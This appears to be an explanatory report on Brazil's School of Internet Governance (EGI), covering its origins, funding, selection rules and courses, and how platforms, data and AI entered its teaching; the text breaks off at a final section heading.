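# Brazil's School of Internet Governance (EGI) and its teaching on artificial intelligence

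## What the school is and where it came from

The Escola de Governança da Internet no Brasil (EGI), or Brazilian School of Internet Governance, is a free training programme for people whose work involves the internet, such as civil servants, business people, researchers, engineers and activists. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) founded it and runs it with NIC.br, the non-profit body that carries out the committee's decisions. Its main activity is an intensive course of about a week, which began in 2014 and has room for around 35 students a year. Internet governance is the making of shared rules, standards and decisions that shape how the internet develops and how people use it. It includes the allocation of network addresses and the regulation of social media. The school added artificial intelligence to its teaching as another internet governance subject.

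### The committee and the body that works for it

CGI.br dates from 1995 and draws up guidelines and recommendations for the internet in Brazil, including the rules for web addresses that end in .br. It is neither a state agency nor a non-governmental organisation. NIC.br's annual report, *Relatório Anual 2025*, lists 21 members for December 2025. Nine represent government, four business, four the "third sector" (the usual Brazilian name for civil-society organisations) and three the scientific and technical community. The last is an internet expert, Demi Getschko, who is also NIC.br's chief executive. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2026), an alliance of 43 civil-society and academic groups, counts ten government seats in its guide to the committee's elections, apparently because it includes the expert. Government members are a minority on either count.

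That balance is fairly recent. Until 2003, two ministries appointed the members from business, academia and civil society. Since then, each sector has elected its own members, who serve three-year terms without pay. The elected members on the December 2025 list won their seats in 2023, and voting for the next term is scheduled for 9 to 13 November 2026, according to the coalition's guide. Specialists use the term "multistakeholder" for decision-making that includes government, business, civil society and technical or academic experts. CGI.br's members look for consensus before they vote. The school exists in large part to explain and spread the multistakeholder model.

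NIC.br took over the committee's practical work in 2005. It registers .br domain names, distributes the numerical addresses that identify machines on the network, handles reports of security incidents and compiles statistics on how Brazilians use the internet. It also houses an artificial intelligence observatory, OBIA.

Domain names pay for much of this. They brought in R$193.6 million in 2025, up from R$106.3 million in 2016 and about half of NIC.br's total income of R$384.8 million. *CGI.br divulga lista de workshops selecionados para o 13º Fórum da Internet* (2023), a pair of NIC.br press notices, attributes all of NIC.br's revenue to essentially private activities. By that account, the school can teach for free without using tax money.

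How much of the money goes to the school is unknown. CGI.br (2026) set aside R$35.8 million for its own activities in its spending plan for the year, including R$3.3 million for the Brazilian Internet Forum (its yearly public conference) and R$1.2 million for a youth programme, but the plan has no line for the school. NIC.br's accounts sort spending by kind, such as salaries or travel, not by programme.

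### The ten principles

CGI.br's *Escola de Governança da Internet no Brasil*, a slide presentation from May 2024, names as the school's foundation the committee's *Decálogo*, a list of ten principles for the governance and use of the internet. Counsellors (the committee's word for its members) began work on the list in 2007 and adopted it by consensus in 2009. Its headings are:

- freedom, privacy and human rights
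- democratic and collaborative governance
- universality
- diversity
- innovation
- neutrality of the network
- non-liability of the network, meaning that action against illegal conduct should fall on those responsible and not on the means of transmission
- functionality, security and stability
- standards and interoperability
- a legal and regulatory environment that preserves the internet as a space for collaboration

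The neutrality principle has probably had the most effect outside the committee. It allows network operators to filter or favour traffic only on technical and ethical grounds, which rules out deals to speed up one firm's videos or slow down a rival's calls. The rule later entered the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's general internet law, which the president signed in April 2014, about three weeks before CGI.br launched the school. Coalizão Direitos na Rede credits the whole list of principles with shaping the law's first draft. The coalition backs candidates for the committee and has an interest in its reputation, but it cites several scholars of the law's history and acknowledges that activists, legislators and companies also contributed much to the law.

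The principles' influence on the teaching is less clear. At the launch, CGI.br promised that the school would discuss every theme connected with them, but the 2024 slides show the intensive course divided into five thematic blocks that do not follow the ten principles. The principles seem to serve more as a statement of values than as a syllabus.

### The founding, and what came from Meissen

CGI.br's slides date the school to 2013, but the public launch came on 15 May 2014, when NIC.br published *CGI.br promove curso sobre Governança da Internet* (2014), a press notice that presented the school and its first course together. The committee may well have planned the school in 2013 and opened it the year after. After some preparatory work online, the first class was due to meet in a São Paulo hotel from 10 to 15 August 2014 for 40 hours of teaching. There were 35 places, and students paid nothing.

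Hartmut Glaser, CGI.br's executive secretary and a director of NIC.br, has the best claim to be the school's founder. Glaser coordinated its steering group in 2014 and taught on the first course. NIC.br was calling Glaser the school's director by 2017, and in March 2023 called Glaser its *idealizador*, the person who conceived it. Glaser gave two reasons for the course in the launch notice: Brazil already had a prominent part in the global debate on internet governance, and professionals from different sectors would learn from one another and make new contacts.

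EGI's design came from the European Summer School on Internet Governance (EuroSSIG), which has met in Meissen, Germany, since 2007. CGI.br regards EuroSSIG as the first school of its kind in the world. Its founders were responding to a United Nations working group that had found too little research and teaching on internet governance, and many other regions later copied the school, according to *Reports on the 10th European Summer School on Internet Governance (EuroSSIG)*, a message to the mailing list of Europe's internet-address registry.

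EuroSSIG's format has changed little. In their announcement of the first edition, *Summer School Internet Governance*, the organisers promised 40 hours of lectures and seminars over six days, in a church academy on the site of a former monastery. Students would come from different sectors and study the technical, political, legal, economic and cultural sides of internet governance. Petrova counted 30 students and 30 teachers at the 2016 edition (*EuroSSIG*). In August 2021 the pandemic reduced the number of students to 18, from 15 countries, and most of the teachers took part by video (CircleID, *Learning in a Multistakeholder Environment*, 2021). For 2023, Digital Watch's *17th European Summer School on Internet Governance (EuroSSIG)* lists lectures, case presentations, small-group sessions and a practical exercise in multistakeholder work.

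The Brazilian course of 2014 looks like a close copy of this: it had the same 40 hours in six days, a class of about the same size, and the same deliberate mix of sectors. CGI.br's slides also include a practical activity among the five blocks. But CGI.br charges no fee. *EuroSSIG 2012*, a call for applications, lists a fee of 1,000 euros plus tax, including lodging and meals, or half that for master's students. Students from developing countries could apply for a fellowship. EuroSSIG draws its students from around the world, whereas the Brazilian school requires fluent Portuguese and concentrates on Brazil's own institutions and debates.

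EuroSSIG students live together in Meissen for the week, a practice the Brazilian school may have adopted only later. Its notices for 2014 and 2017 gave São Paulo as the place and did not mention lodging. NIC.br first explained in its report for 2022 that a hotel in Itapecerica da Serra, a town outside the city, had allowed it to adopt a "totally immersive" week on the EuroSSIG pattern. The wording suggests, but does not prove, that the earlier classes were less fully residential.

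### From the first class to the eleventh

The course had grown from 40 hours to 50 by its fourth class, in August 2017, according to NIC.br's *Escola de Governança da Internet no Brasil abre inscrições para Curso Intensivo* (2017). It was still 50 hours long in 2025 and still had 35 places in 2026.

The seventh class was due to meet in early July 2020, but the pandemic prevented it, and the school held three online meetings that week based on the planned programme. More online events followed, according to EGI's *Eventos e debates online*. In 2020 the school held debates with research groups at the University of Brasília and the Federal University of Juiz de Fora. In March and April 2021 it ran an international seminar whose speakers included Wolfgang Kleinwächter, the head of EuroSSIG, and in September it ran a series with Anatel, Brazil's telecommunications regulator. These events were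 open to the public and many are still available on video, so they could reach far more people than the course. They lacked the course's week of shared meals and group work, which some former students rated as highly as the lessons in comments that CGI.br chose for its slides.

Residential teaching resumed in 2022, from 10 to 16 July. The 2023 course was the eighth, which supports a two-year gap, since the 2022 class must have taken the number meant for 2020. Since 2022 the course has been held in July and, at least in 2022, 2023 and 2025, in Itapecerica da Serra. EGI's *Seleção XI Turma do Curso Intensivo da Escola de Governança da Internet* (2026) scheduled the eleventh class for 26 to 31 July 2026 in a new location, Embu das Artes, also near São Paulo. CGI.br promised to pay for lodging and for transport from the city, and students from elsewhere could ask for help with the journey.

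### The other courses

The distance course takes in more people each year than the intensive one. It is free and assumes little prior knowledge. Students complete its seven modules online, a total of 35 hours, in up to seven weeks between September and November. The modules explain how the internet works, who governs it and how, then cover the rise of the Web and the problems that have come with the network's growth. In 2022 the school taught two classes of 50, with some sessions live and others self-paced. By 2025 the classes had grown to 60 and the course was largely self-guided. Students watched recorded lessons and webinars, and joined live meetings to ask questions or go deeper into a topic.

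NIC.br reports that 148 people completed one of the two courses in 2025, but does not give separate figures for each. If the intensive class had its usual 35 students, the two courses had 155 places in total, so very few students can have dropped out, which would be unusually good for free online teaching. However, the intensive class may have been larger than usual.

Since 2025 the school has also offered short courses for particular professions and places. It taught community leaders in Belo Horizonte in April 2025, and in November it gave a course on the internet and science journalism with Labjor, a journalism research centre at the University of Campinas. Its first course for the legal professions was due to run in Brasília from 24 to 27 March 2026. ENFAM (2026), the national training school for judges, wrote to the judicial school of Minas Gerais to offer places on the course, which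 gave EGI a direct way to reach people working in the courts.

### A new home in 2025

For most of its history, the school was one of many tasks for the staff who advise CGI.br. This team of about 25 also prepared the committee's monthly meetings, followed bills in Congress, wrote briefings for international conferences and organised the Brazilian Internet Forum. In 2025 NIC.br divided the team into three departments. One of them, the Centro de Referência e Capacitação em Governança da Internet (Ceregi.br), is a reference and training centre that now runs the school and the committee's youth programme. Its manager is Carlos Francisco Cecconi (CGI.br, 2026), who led the team before it was divided.

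Ceregi.br is both a training department and a library and archive. By the end of 2025 it had catalogued some 2,500 books and periodicals, with shelf space for nearly twice as many, and about 4,000 digital items such as publications, podcasts and event recordings. NIC.br had been planning this collection since at least 2022, so the new centre brought together work already under way. The change places the school in a department whose main work is teaching and documentation. Starting with the 2026 annual report, NIC.br intends each of the three departments to report separately, which may produce a fuller account of the school than the two pages it received for 2025.

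## How the intensive course selects and teaches

The intensive course soon had far more applicants than places. NIC.br counted 100 applications for 35 places in 2014, 150 for 35 places in 2015, and 200 in 2016. The acceptance rate fell from about a third in 2014 to under a quarter in 2015, and to under a fifth in 2016 if the class was still the same size. In 2014 the school judged applicants on a CV and one text about internet governance. It now scores them in a competition with detailed rules.

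### Applying for the 2026 class

Anyone over 18 who is involved with the internet and its governance may apply, according to EGI's 2026 selection notice. Applicants must speak fluent Portuguese and be free to stay at the course hotel for the whole week. EGI sets no upper age limit, requires no degree and holds no interviews.

Applicants had from 10 March to 12 April to complete an online form and attach a CV of up to three pages. On the form, they wrote up to 300 words on how the course content related to their professional goals and up to 150 words on their potential to pass on what they learned. They also wrote a motivation letter of 250 to 450 words, which had to include a critical reflection on an internet governance topic of their choice.

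Evaluators then marked each application on six criteria, with weights that add up to 100.

| Part of the application | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| CV | Paid or voluntary work with a group or organisation active in one of the internet governance sectors | 20 |
| Motivation letter | Well-founded reasons for applying and a coherent account of the applicant's interests | 20 |
| Motivation letter | Coherent and grammatical writing | 10 |
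| Motivation letter | Knowledge of internet governance topics | 10 |
| Short texts | Potential to spread knowledge through personal and professional networks | 20 |
| Short texts | Fit between professional interests and the course topics | 20 |

An applicant's record is worth 20 of the 100 points, and the other 80 depend on what the applicant writes. Knowledge of the subject counts for no more than good grammar, and half as much as the ability to pass on what the course teaches. The school seems to care more about whether applicants will reach others than whether they are already experts. The system probably also favours people who write well and can describe their work in the school's terms.

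The evaluators are all former students of the school. EGI's staff choose a new committee every year, with a mix of sectors, regions, genders and professions, and train its members before they start. Each member marks applicants separately, and the final mark is the simple average. Former students know what the week demands and who might benefit from it, but they may also prefer applicants who think as they do. The averaging and the mixed membership should limit that tendency.

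After marking, the school applies diversity criteria to the group as a whole, using information from the application form to try to balance sector, region, gender, race and field of work. EGI sets no quotas in the notice and does not explain how far it will depart from the order of marks, so a high mark does not guarantee a place. In its 2023 notice, NIC.br named region, sector and gender as the main diversity considerations. Race is an explicit criterion in the 2026 rules.

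EGI planned to announce the 2026 class on 25 May and gave successful applicants a week to confirm. Any unconfirmed place would go to the next person on a waiting list.

### Penalties and the rule on AI

Applicants lose 5% of their final mark for each text that exceeds its word limit, and another 5% for each extra page of the CV. An applicant with an average of 82 who overruns one text and sends a four-page CV, one page over the limit, would drop to about 74. That loss of eight points is almost as large as the maximum an applicant can earn for good writing.

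The notice is inconsistent on this point. Its section on invalid applications lists exceeding a size limit as grounds for automatic disqualification. The school probably applies the 5% deductions, since they are more specific, but an applicant could not safely rely on that.

The school uses software to check for plagiarism, which means immediate disqualification. Applicants must also be the sole authors of their texts, and using artificial intelligence such as ChatGPT or Gemini to produce them may lead to disqualification. The writing is worth 80 points, and evaluators would learn little about an applicant from a letter written by a chatbot.

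It may be hard to enforce, however. In the notice, EGI does not explain how evaluators would recognise AI-written text, or distinguish between using a chatbot to write a letter and using one to correct its grammar. Correcting grammar this way is tempting, especially for applicants with less formal schooling, because grammar and coherence carry 10 points.

### The content of the week

In its 2024 slides, CGI.br divides the course into five thematic axes:

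- technical infrastructure, the workings of the internet and its governance
- the spread of the Web and the effects of the application layer, meaning the websites, apps and platforms that run on top of the network
- rights and legislation
- emerging issues
- a practical activity

The technical block is for all students, including lawyers and activists. One of the school's stated principles is to help people take part in the internet's development with a technical grounding. This grounding matters for policy because a student who understands how networks carry traffic can better judge whether an order to block a website would work.

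CGI.br keeps some "structuring" topics in the course every year and changes the rest as the internet changes. It does not name the permanent topics in the slides, but the technical basics are almost certainly among them. The 2023 course covered them, along with the history of the network, and they opened the three online meetings that replaced the 2020 course.

In those meetings, as EGI lists them, participants got technical and legal background before hearing a debate among people from different sectors. Antônio Moreiras of NIC.br spent an hour on the technical foundations of the internet. The next day, the legal scholar Danilo Doneda spent an hour on freedom of expression and internet intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's content. On the third day, Doneda joined a two-hour debate on platform regulation and disinformation with a CGI.br counsellor, a lawyer, an official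 from the science and communications ministry and a member of Intervozes, a civil-society group.

The changing topics tend to follow public debate. In 2017 they included data protection, encryption, blockchain and the Internet of Things. In 2018, a presidential election year, network neutrality and fake news took priority, according to a short post about one participant by INTRIG (2018), a research group at the University of Campinas. By 2023 the advertised topics were platform regulation, human rights and diversity, and digital education.

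### Timetable and methods

Students in the 2026 class had to be present from 08:30 to 21:30. Five such days come to 65 hours, enough for the 50 hours of teaching in recent editions and about three hours a day for meals and breaks. The long days also explain why the school insists that students stay at the hotel. Someone who had to work in the evenings could not follow the programme.

The course combines lectures, workshops, debates, case studies and activities that the students develop themselves. In CATS.natal's *Expansão do Ensino de Governança da Internet* (2020), a report on a workshop at that year's Brazilian Internet Forum, Juliano Cappi, a CGI.br adviser who worked on the school, describes how one of its teachers used advertisements for internet plans to explain network neutrality. The method suits the subject well because students can ask, for instance, whether an operator's offer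 of unlimited use of one messaging app helps customers or gives that app an unfair advantage over its rivals, and then turn to the law.

CGI.br names the practical activity in the slides but does not describe it. Students probably propose solutions to critical questions in internet governance, as NIC.br promised in its 2023 notice. The activity may resemble EuroSSIG's exercise in multistakeholder work, but it is unclear whether the Brazilian students play assigned roles, draft a text or present a project.

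At the end of each day, students fill in a questionnaire about that day's activities, and at the end of the week they assess the whole course. The school uses both to revise the content and teaching methods for later editions. Daily forms are better than a single final survey for finding out which sessions worked, because students answer while they still remember each one, but they are much weaker evidence of whether students learned something that lasted.

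The organisers have changed the setting as well as the classes. After training coordinator Luiza Mesquita gave a presentation on the school at CGI.br's May 2024 meeting, Hartmut Glaser, the school's founder, added that changes to the venue and organisation over the years had helped participants make contacts (CGI.br, 2024).

A week is still a short time for five blocks of material. At the 2020 workshop, Olga Cavalli, who coordinates a similar school for Latin America, observed that internet governance schools cover many kinds of knowledge in so little time that they treat them superficially. Marília Maciel of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats and others in digital policy, added that the schools neglect economic subjects, such as the effect of the internet on inequality between countries. Both were talking about the schools in general, but the criticism about depth applies fairly clearly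 to EGI, given its format. Whether the one about economics applies is less certain, though none of the five blocks is specifically economic.

### Who teaches

The teachers are counsellors and advisers of CGI.br, staff of NIC.br, and outside experts. NIC.br named some of them in its notices for 2014 and 2017, with their posts but not the classes they taught, so their subjects are partly inferred.

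Carlos A. Afonso was a counsellor in both years and by 2017 also headed the Brazilian chapter of the Internet Society, an international association that promotes an open internet. He had created Alternex, the first Brazilian internet provider for civil-society organisations, and directed Instituto Nupef, a non-profit institute. This experience made him well placed to explain how civil society came to help run the Brazilian internet. Demi Getschko, NIC.br's chief executive, could teach the technical side of that history and how the .br domain works.

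Two others ran technical departments of NIC.br. Cristine Hoepers managed CERT.br, which handles reports of security incidents, and could draw on real attacks to teach security. Hoepers was still its joint manager in 2025, when it dealt with 548,734 reported incidents, according to NIC.br. Moreiras managed Ceptro.br, which studies network technology and operations, and so was well suited to teach the technical foundations. José Luiz Ribeiro Filho, on the 2014 list, came from outside both bodies. As a director of RNP, the national network for universities and research institutes, Ribeiro Filho knew how to build and run a large public-purpose network.

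These names are old, and NIC.br gave them only as examples. The school's shorter courses suggest that the mix of speakers has lasted. CGI.br (2024) drew up a two-day programme with the State University of Rio Grande do Norte for June 2024. The speakers included the counsellor Rodolfo Avelino, the CGI.br adviser Vinicius Santos and Eduardo Morales of Ceptro.br. A session on culture and preserving knowledge online had speakers from a local-news organisation and the World March of Women, a feminist movement. For the legal course of March 2026, EGI (2026) worked with IDP, a law school in Brasília, and scheduled a welcome by Gilmar Mendes, a Supreme Court judge.

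### Does the school teach its own model?

Teachers who do the work themselves can explain things a textbook leaves out, but they also bring their institution's view. Hoepers gave an example of both at the committee's May 2024 meeting, outside the course. The government was planning a cybersecurity agency with the power to punish companies, and Hoepers warned that companies would then stop sharing information about attacks and report only those that were already public. Hoepers depends on such reports, so the argument is a serious one, but one would also expect it from a body that relies on voluntary cooperation. A regulator might well answer that companies neglect security unless they risk a fine.

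This difficulty is greater when the subject is CGI.br itself and its multistakeholder model. The committee supplies many of the teachers, and the school's own staff choose the former students who mark the applications. In its press notices about the course, NIC.br also describes CGI.br as an internationally praised democratic model in which all sectors share equally in decisions. A student could easily leave with the impression that the model's merits are settled. INTRIG ended its post about the 2018 course by calling Brazilian internet governance a worldwide reference. That judgement may be fair, and one enthusiastic post is weak evidence of bias, but it closely resembles the committee's own account.

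The school responds by presenting differing perspectives, which is one of its stated principles, along with supporting critical thinking. Its 2021 international seminar is some evidence that it does this in practice. EGI asked two foreign academics, Jean-Marie Chenou and Jeanette Hofmann, whether the multistakeholder model had established democratic and inclusive decision-making, and invited them to discuss its failures as well as its merits. However, the moderator was Virgílio Almeida, a former coordinator of CGI.br.

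Some counsellors are themselves critical of the multistakeholder model. At the May 2024 meeting, Rafael Evangelista argued that CGI.br needed to understand the Brazilian version of the model better and had to criticise it to improve it. Evangelista and Avelino later contributed to a collection of essays by Veloso, Wesley and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Internet Governance*, which grew out of a symposium on rethinking the field from an anticolonial point of view. CGI.br supported the project. Avelino had also spoken in the opening session of the 2024 short course, on internet governance and the multistakeholder model, so the school gives a platform to people willing to question its premises.

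This makes it unlikely that EGI simply promotes the model, but most of these critics want to reform it from within. A stronger test would be to give equal time to someone who thinks governments should decide more of these questions themselves. EGI came close in September 2021, with an online session about the obstacles to governments taking part on an equal footing. A CGI.br adviser moderated, and the two speakers represented DiploFoundation and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, not governments.

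## How algorithms, data and AI entered the teaching

Algorithms were a topic of the intensive course by 2017, seven years before the earliest known session with AI in its title. NIC.br promised that the 2017 course would cover subjects that needed Brazilian society's attention, and listed algorithms right after the protection of personal data. The class met a year before Brazil enacted its general data protection law, the LGPD, in August 2018. How the teachers handled algorithms is unknown. Public debate about algorithms at the time was mostly about the software that ranks posts on social media, targets advertising and scores people for credit, much of which already relied on machine learning.

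| Date | Activity | Topics on algorithms, data, platforms or AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Fourth intensive course | Personal data protection, algorithms |
| 2018 | Fifth intensive course | Fake news, network neutrality |
| July and August 2020 | Online debates | Platform regulation, disinformation, app-based work |
| April 2021 | International seminar | Platform business models, surveillance |
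| September 2021 | Online series with Anatel | Rules for online services that compete with telecoms |
| July 2023 | Eighth intensive course | Platform regulation |
| June 2024 | Short course at a state university | AI and work, surveillance capitalism, digital colonialism |
| March 2026 | Course for the legal professions | Digital sovereignty, data protection, children's safety online, elections |

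This record lacks session lists for the intensive courses of 2019 and 2022 to 2026, and a list of the distance course's seven modules. Some of these courses may well have included a class on AI, most likely in the block that CGI.br calls emerging issues, but nothing shows that the school has a permanent AI module.

### Disinformation and the power of platforms

Fake news became a prominent topic in the 2018 course, INTRIG reported, and it was still the starting point when the pandemic moved the school online in 2020. EGI presented its three July meetings as a response to a worldwide wave of bills to control the flow of content, which followed the disinformation around the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum. The school worried that scattered bills would hinder a broader discussion. It wanted legislators to consider privacy and free expression, along with two of CGI.br's ten principles,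 network neutrality and the non-liability of the network.

Much of the argument over platform regulation is about who should be liable for illegal content. Under the Marco Civil at the time, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. Companies therefore had little reason to delete lawful posts out of caution, but victims had to wait for a judge's decision. Ranking algorithms make this rule harder to defend, because a company that recommends a post to a million people has done more than host it. Algorithms probably entered the school's discussions of regulation mainly through this question of liability.

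In the same announcement, EGI mentioned the growing weight of the platforms' *sistemas autônomos* (autonomous systems) in the flow of data. EGI almost certainly meant the term in its network engineering sense, a group of networks under one operator's control, rather than AI.

The debates of August 2020, held with the University of Brasília, went further into the economics. EGI described disinformation as an industry with its own economic logic, which people enter for political or financial gain, rather than an accident of online communication. If so, removing false posts one by one would do little while people still gain from producing them. Another session covered political uses of the internet in South America, including protests by Brazilian app-based drivers. Its speakers included Ludmilla Costhek Abílio, a sociologist of work. The school was therefore discussing platform work four years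 before it is known to have connected the subject with AI.

The 2021 international seminar included a block called "Platforms, Power and Surveillance". On 13 April Wolfgang Kleinwächter and Renata Ávila, a human rights lawyer, discussed how to keep the Web open when most people use it through a few private services. The next day Selena Nemorin, a researcher at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, who wrote *The Costs of Connection* with Nick Couldry, spoke in a session on new business models and the "dystopias of innovation". In the book, Mejias and Couldry argue that companies now appropriate human life through data much as colonial powers appropriated land and labour. EGI asked the speakers how to deal with the power of the new services and avoid monopolies. According to NIC.br, Hartmut Glaser had said beforehand that the seminar would be a basis for future publications. The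 school put a full transcript online, so later teachers could use the material.

The last of the four debates in the September 2021 series with Anatel was about whether online services that replace traditional telecoms should follow the same rules. EGI gave the example of a levy that helps fund Brazilian cinema and that companies sending content over the internet did not pay. Miriam Wimmer of the national data protection authority was one of the two speakers.

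EGI did not mention AI in its descriptions of the July and August 2020 debates or the 2021 events. This is unsurprising, since ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022.

### Two days in Mossoró

The fullest example of AI in the school's teaching is the short course held on 5 and 6 June 2024 at the State University of Rio Grande do Norte (UERN), in the north-eastern city of Mossoró. NIC.br gives its title, in translation, as "Internet and Communication: impacts of private control of the network and of online cultural diversity". One of the eight sessions had AI in its title, and it lasted 90 minutes out of about twelve and a half hours. At the Brazilian Internet Forum two weeks earlier, nine of the 27 workshops had AI in their titles, on subjects from policing to copyright. The forum's workshops come from public proposals, so people in the field were already keen to discuss AI.

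CGI.br published only titles and speakers for the UERN course, so the speakers' arguments are unknown. But three of the afternoon titles refer to well-known debates.

Kenzo Soares of DigiLabour, a research group on work and digital technology, taught the session on platforms, AI and the labour market. On a delivery or ride-hailing app, software assigns jobs, sets pay, collects customers' ratings and may suspend workers whose ratings fall. Critics argue that this gives the company an employer's control without an employer's duties, and that workers cannot contest rules they cannot see. AI also raises the question of which tasks companies will automate, and it creates poorly paid jobs, such as labelling data to train models. The main objection to the critics' view is that apps offer work to people who have trouble finding it elsewhere, at hours they choose, and that treating them all as employees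 could reduce both the work and the flexibility. That is a serious argument about employment status, but it does not justify secret rules, because a law could require companies to explain suspensions without making every driver an employee.

CGI.br assigned the session on surveillance capitalism to Sergio Amadeu of the Federal University of ABC, but had not yet confirmed Amadeu's attendance. Shoshana Zuboff, an American scholar of business, popularised the term. In Zuboff's account, a company records more about its users than it needs to provide the service. It then uses machine learning to predict what they will do, and sells the predictions, mainly to advertisers. Since a prediction is worth more when it comes true, the company also has a reason to nudge people towards the predicted behaviour. The theory explains well why so many free services collect so much data. The process it describes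 depends on datafication, the turning of people's activities into data that can be collected, analysed and sold.

It is less convincing on manipulation, a word in the title of Amadeu's session. An advertiser may reach people who were going to buy anyway, and the companies that sell targeted advertising have an incentive to exaggerate its power. Some critics therefore think the deeper problem is monopoly. If people stay with a service mainly because they have no alternative, competition law may help them more than new limits on data collection.

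Rodolfo Avelino, the CGI.br counsellor, spoke on digital colonialism and the decline of cultural diversity. The term has two main uses. Couldry and Mejias use it for companies taking data from people everywhere, including in rich countries. Others use it for the dependence of poorer countries on foreign companies, mostly American, that own the platforms, store the data and keep most of the profit. Avelino's title suggests the second use, along with a concern that local languages and culture may lose their audience if foreign companies decide what to recommend. NIC.br's own research gives this concern some support. In 2024 its web technology centre, Ceweb.br, reported on a paper that found visits heavily concentrated on very few sites, typically US commercial platforms that do not depend on subscriptions.

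Critics usually object that colonialism meant conquest, slavery and mass killing, whereas people sign up for a social network and get something useful from it. Defenders answer that they are comparing the large-scale taking of resources, not the violence. The comparison can still mislead. National ownership alone would not protect anyone's privacy, because a Brazilian company could collect the same data and use it in the same way. The argument is stronger on dependence, because a government has less bargaining power with a company whose services it cannot replace.

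Students may not have heard these objections, though they had reason to. Each of the three sessions had a single speaker, and nobody on the two-day programme came from a technology company or a government ministry. In that respect, the course was less balanced than the school's multistakeholder principles suggest, although the audience could raise objections.

### The legal course and the AI bill

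In March 2026, EGI and the law school IDP ran a four-day course for the legal professions, which opened with a broader panel. EGI designed the course to help lawyers and judges with the technical and legal questions that the internet raises for their work.

The opening panel was about digital sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to run and make its own decisions about the digital systems it depends on. IDP's *Seminar marks the opening of the legal course* lists as speakers Renata Mielli, who coordinates CGI.br; Lorrayne Porciuncula of the Datasphere Initiative; Beatriz Vasconcellos of the president's Civil House; and Sergio Sgobbi of Brasscom, an association of technology companies. The panel argued that sovereignty requires infrastructure, data, trained people and the capacity to innovate as well as regulation, and IDP reports no disagreement among the speakers. The panel also named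 dependence on foreign infrastructure for data processing as one of Brazil's weaknesses.

The panel counted Brazil's potential in AI among the country's strategic assets, along with its mostly renewable electricity, its large consumer market and NIC.br's management of the technical infrastructure. But AI needs a great deal of data processing, for which the panel thought Brazil depended on others. Cheap renewable power could attract data centres, though if foreign companies own them, Brazil would gain investment and jobs without necessarily gaining much control.

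Sovereignty may also break up the single global internet if governments each insist on controlling their part of the network. At its 2021 seminar, EGI held a session on threats of blocking and fragmentation with Milton Mueller, an American scholar who has written a book on the subject.

After the opening, the syllabus had seven classes, about twelve hours in all. They covered:

- how the internet works, and what legislative proposals would mean for it
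- the regulatory debate in Brazil
- fundamental rights and the decisions of the Supreme Court
- the Marco Civil
- data protection and the LGPD
- the new law on children's safety online, known as ECA Digital
- election rules online

None of the titles includes AI, but some of the classes almost certainly covered it. The LGPD, for example, gives people the right to request a review of decisions that a company or public body makes solely by automated means, such as refusing credit. AI was also likely to come up in teaching about elections, since NIC.br's web technology centre expected its use to grow a great deal because of the 2026 electoral calendar.

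The AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is also absent from the titles, and from those of the UERN course. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a commission of jurists wrote the base text in 2022 and Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill in May 2023. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and it then went to a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies. The bill defines an AI system as one that infers from data how to produce results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition is broad enough to cover both chatbots and the recommendation algorithms at the centre of the platform debate.

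The school had people who could teach the bill. Laura Schertel Mendes, who taught the class on fundamental rights, was the rapporteur of the commission of jurists. Bruno Bioni, who taught data protection, and Miriam Wimmer, one of the two teachers on children's safety, were members of the commission. Someone probably discussed the bill during the four days, most likely in the two classes on legislative proposals and the regulatory debate, but there is no direct evidence of this.

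AI was more prominent at a related three-day summer school in Brasília in May 2025, which EGI did not run as its own course. The Danilo Doneda International Chair, under which the legal course also took place, held the event. The chair is a partnership between CGI.br and IDP, named after the legal scholar who taught in the 2020 meetings. IDP's *Danilo Doneda International Catedra opens call to researchers at Summer School 2025* (2025) lists AI first among five topics. IDP's *Chamada para Pesquisadores Apresentadores na Summer School 2025* (2025) allowed master's students, doctoral students and recent graduates to present their own research, but required them to relate their topic to personal data protection or explain their line of research.

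### AI as a question of work, rights and sovereignty

The school has mostly approached AI through problems it already taught. At UERN, AI was discussed as a tool companies use to manage or replace workers. In the legal course, it was discussed as a national asset, and perhaps also as a source of cases about data and elections. This approach suits a school of internet governance. Its students can apply existing laws, and its teachers know the companies involved, since many of the firms that run the large platforms also develop AI.

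The titles of both courses omit model safety (how to keep an AI system from behaving in harmful ways), evaluation (how to test what it can do) and catastrophic risk, such as the use of AI to build weapons or a loss of human control over it. EGI's descriptions of the 2020 and 2021 debates do not mention these subjects either. Their absence from the legal course is the most significant because that course is the most recent, but it had about twelve hours to cover a large body of existing law. The intensive course is about four times as long and could have covered them.

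If the intensive course has the same gap, a judge who had taken only the legal course would be fairly well prepared for a case about an automated refusal of credit, but might struggle with a dispute over whether a developer had tested a model properly before releasing it. Brazilian courts may well see such disputes if Congress passes the AI bill.

### What CGI.br and NIC.br could contribute

CGI.br and NIC.br have considerable expertise on AI that the school could use. In June 2024, the month of the UERN course, CGI.br made AI one of its seven priority themes for 2024 to 2027. It then passed a resolution on an AI working group, which NIC.br listed as active in 2025. In CGI.br's working groups, counsellors and staff prepare background papers, reports and workshops together. NIC.br did not say which of the 2025 results came from the AI group.

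NIC.br's research would be at least as useful for teaching. Its AI observatory, OBIA, gathers evidence on how different sectors use the technology. Cetic.br, the department that compiles its internet statistics, advises on a survey of AI adoption in the federal government, according to its *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Executivo Federal*. A teacher could use such figures to show civil servants how their colleagues use AI. Cetic.br has also translated a complete course for public managers by UNESCO and the University of Oxford. Its *Free online course on AI and Digital Transformation in Government* (2026) announced the Portuguese version, which is free. EGI could recommend the course to students instead of writing its own introduction.

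Ceweb.br, which studies how AI is changing the Web, reported that AI moved so fast in 2025 that its researchers had to keep revising their analyses and hypotheses. The school's distance course now relies largely on recorded lessons, and those about AI could be out of date within a year.

NIC.br's departments supply the school with teachers on other subjects. At UERN, Eduardo Morales of Ceptro.br taught the technical foundations, and Cetic.br was on the opening panel. There is no similar evidence that the departments supply teachers on AI. No programme or report connects the working group or the observatory with a class at the school, and CGI.br chose an outside speaker, Kenzo Soares, for the one session known to have AI in its title.

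## What the school adds to Brazil's policy community

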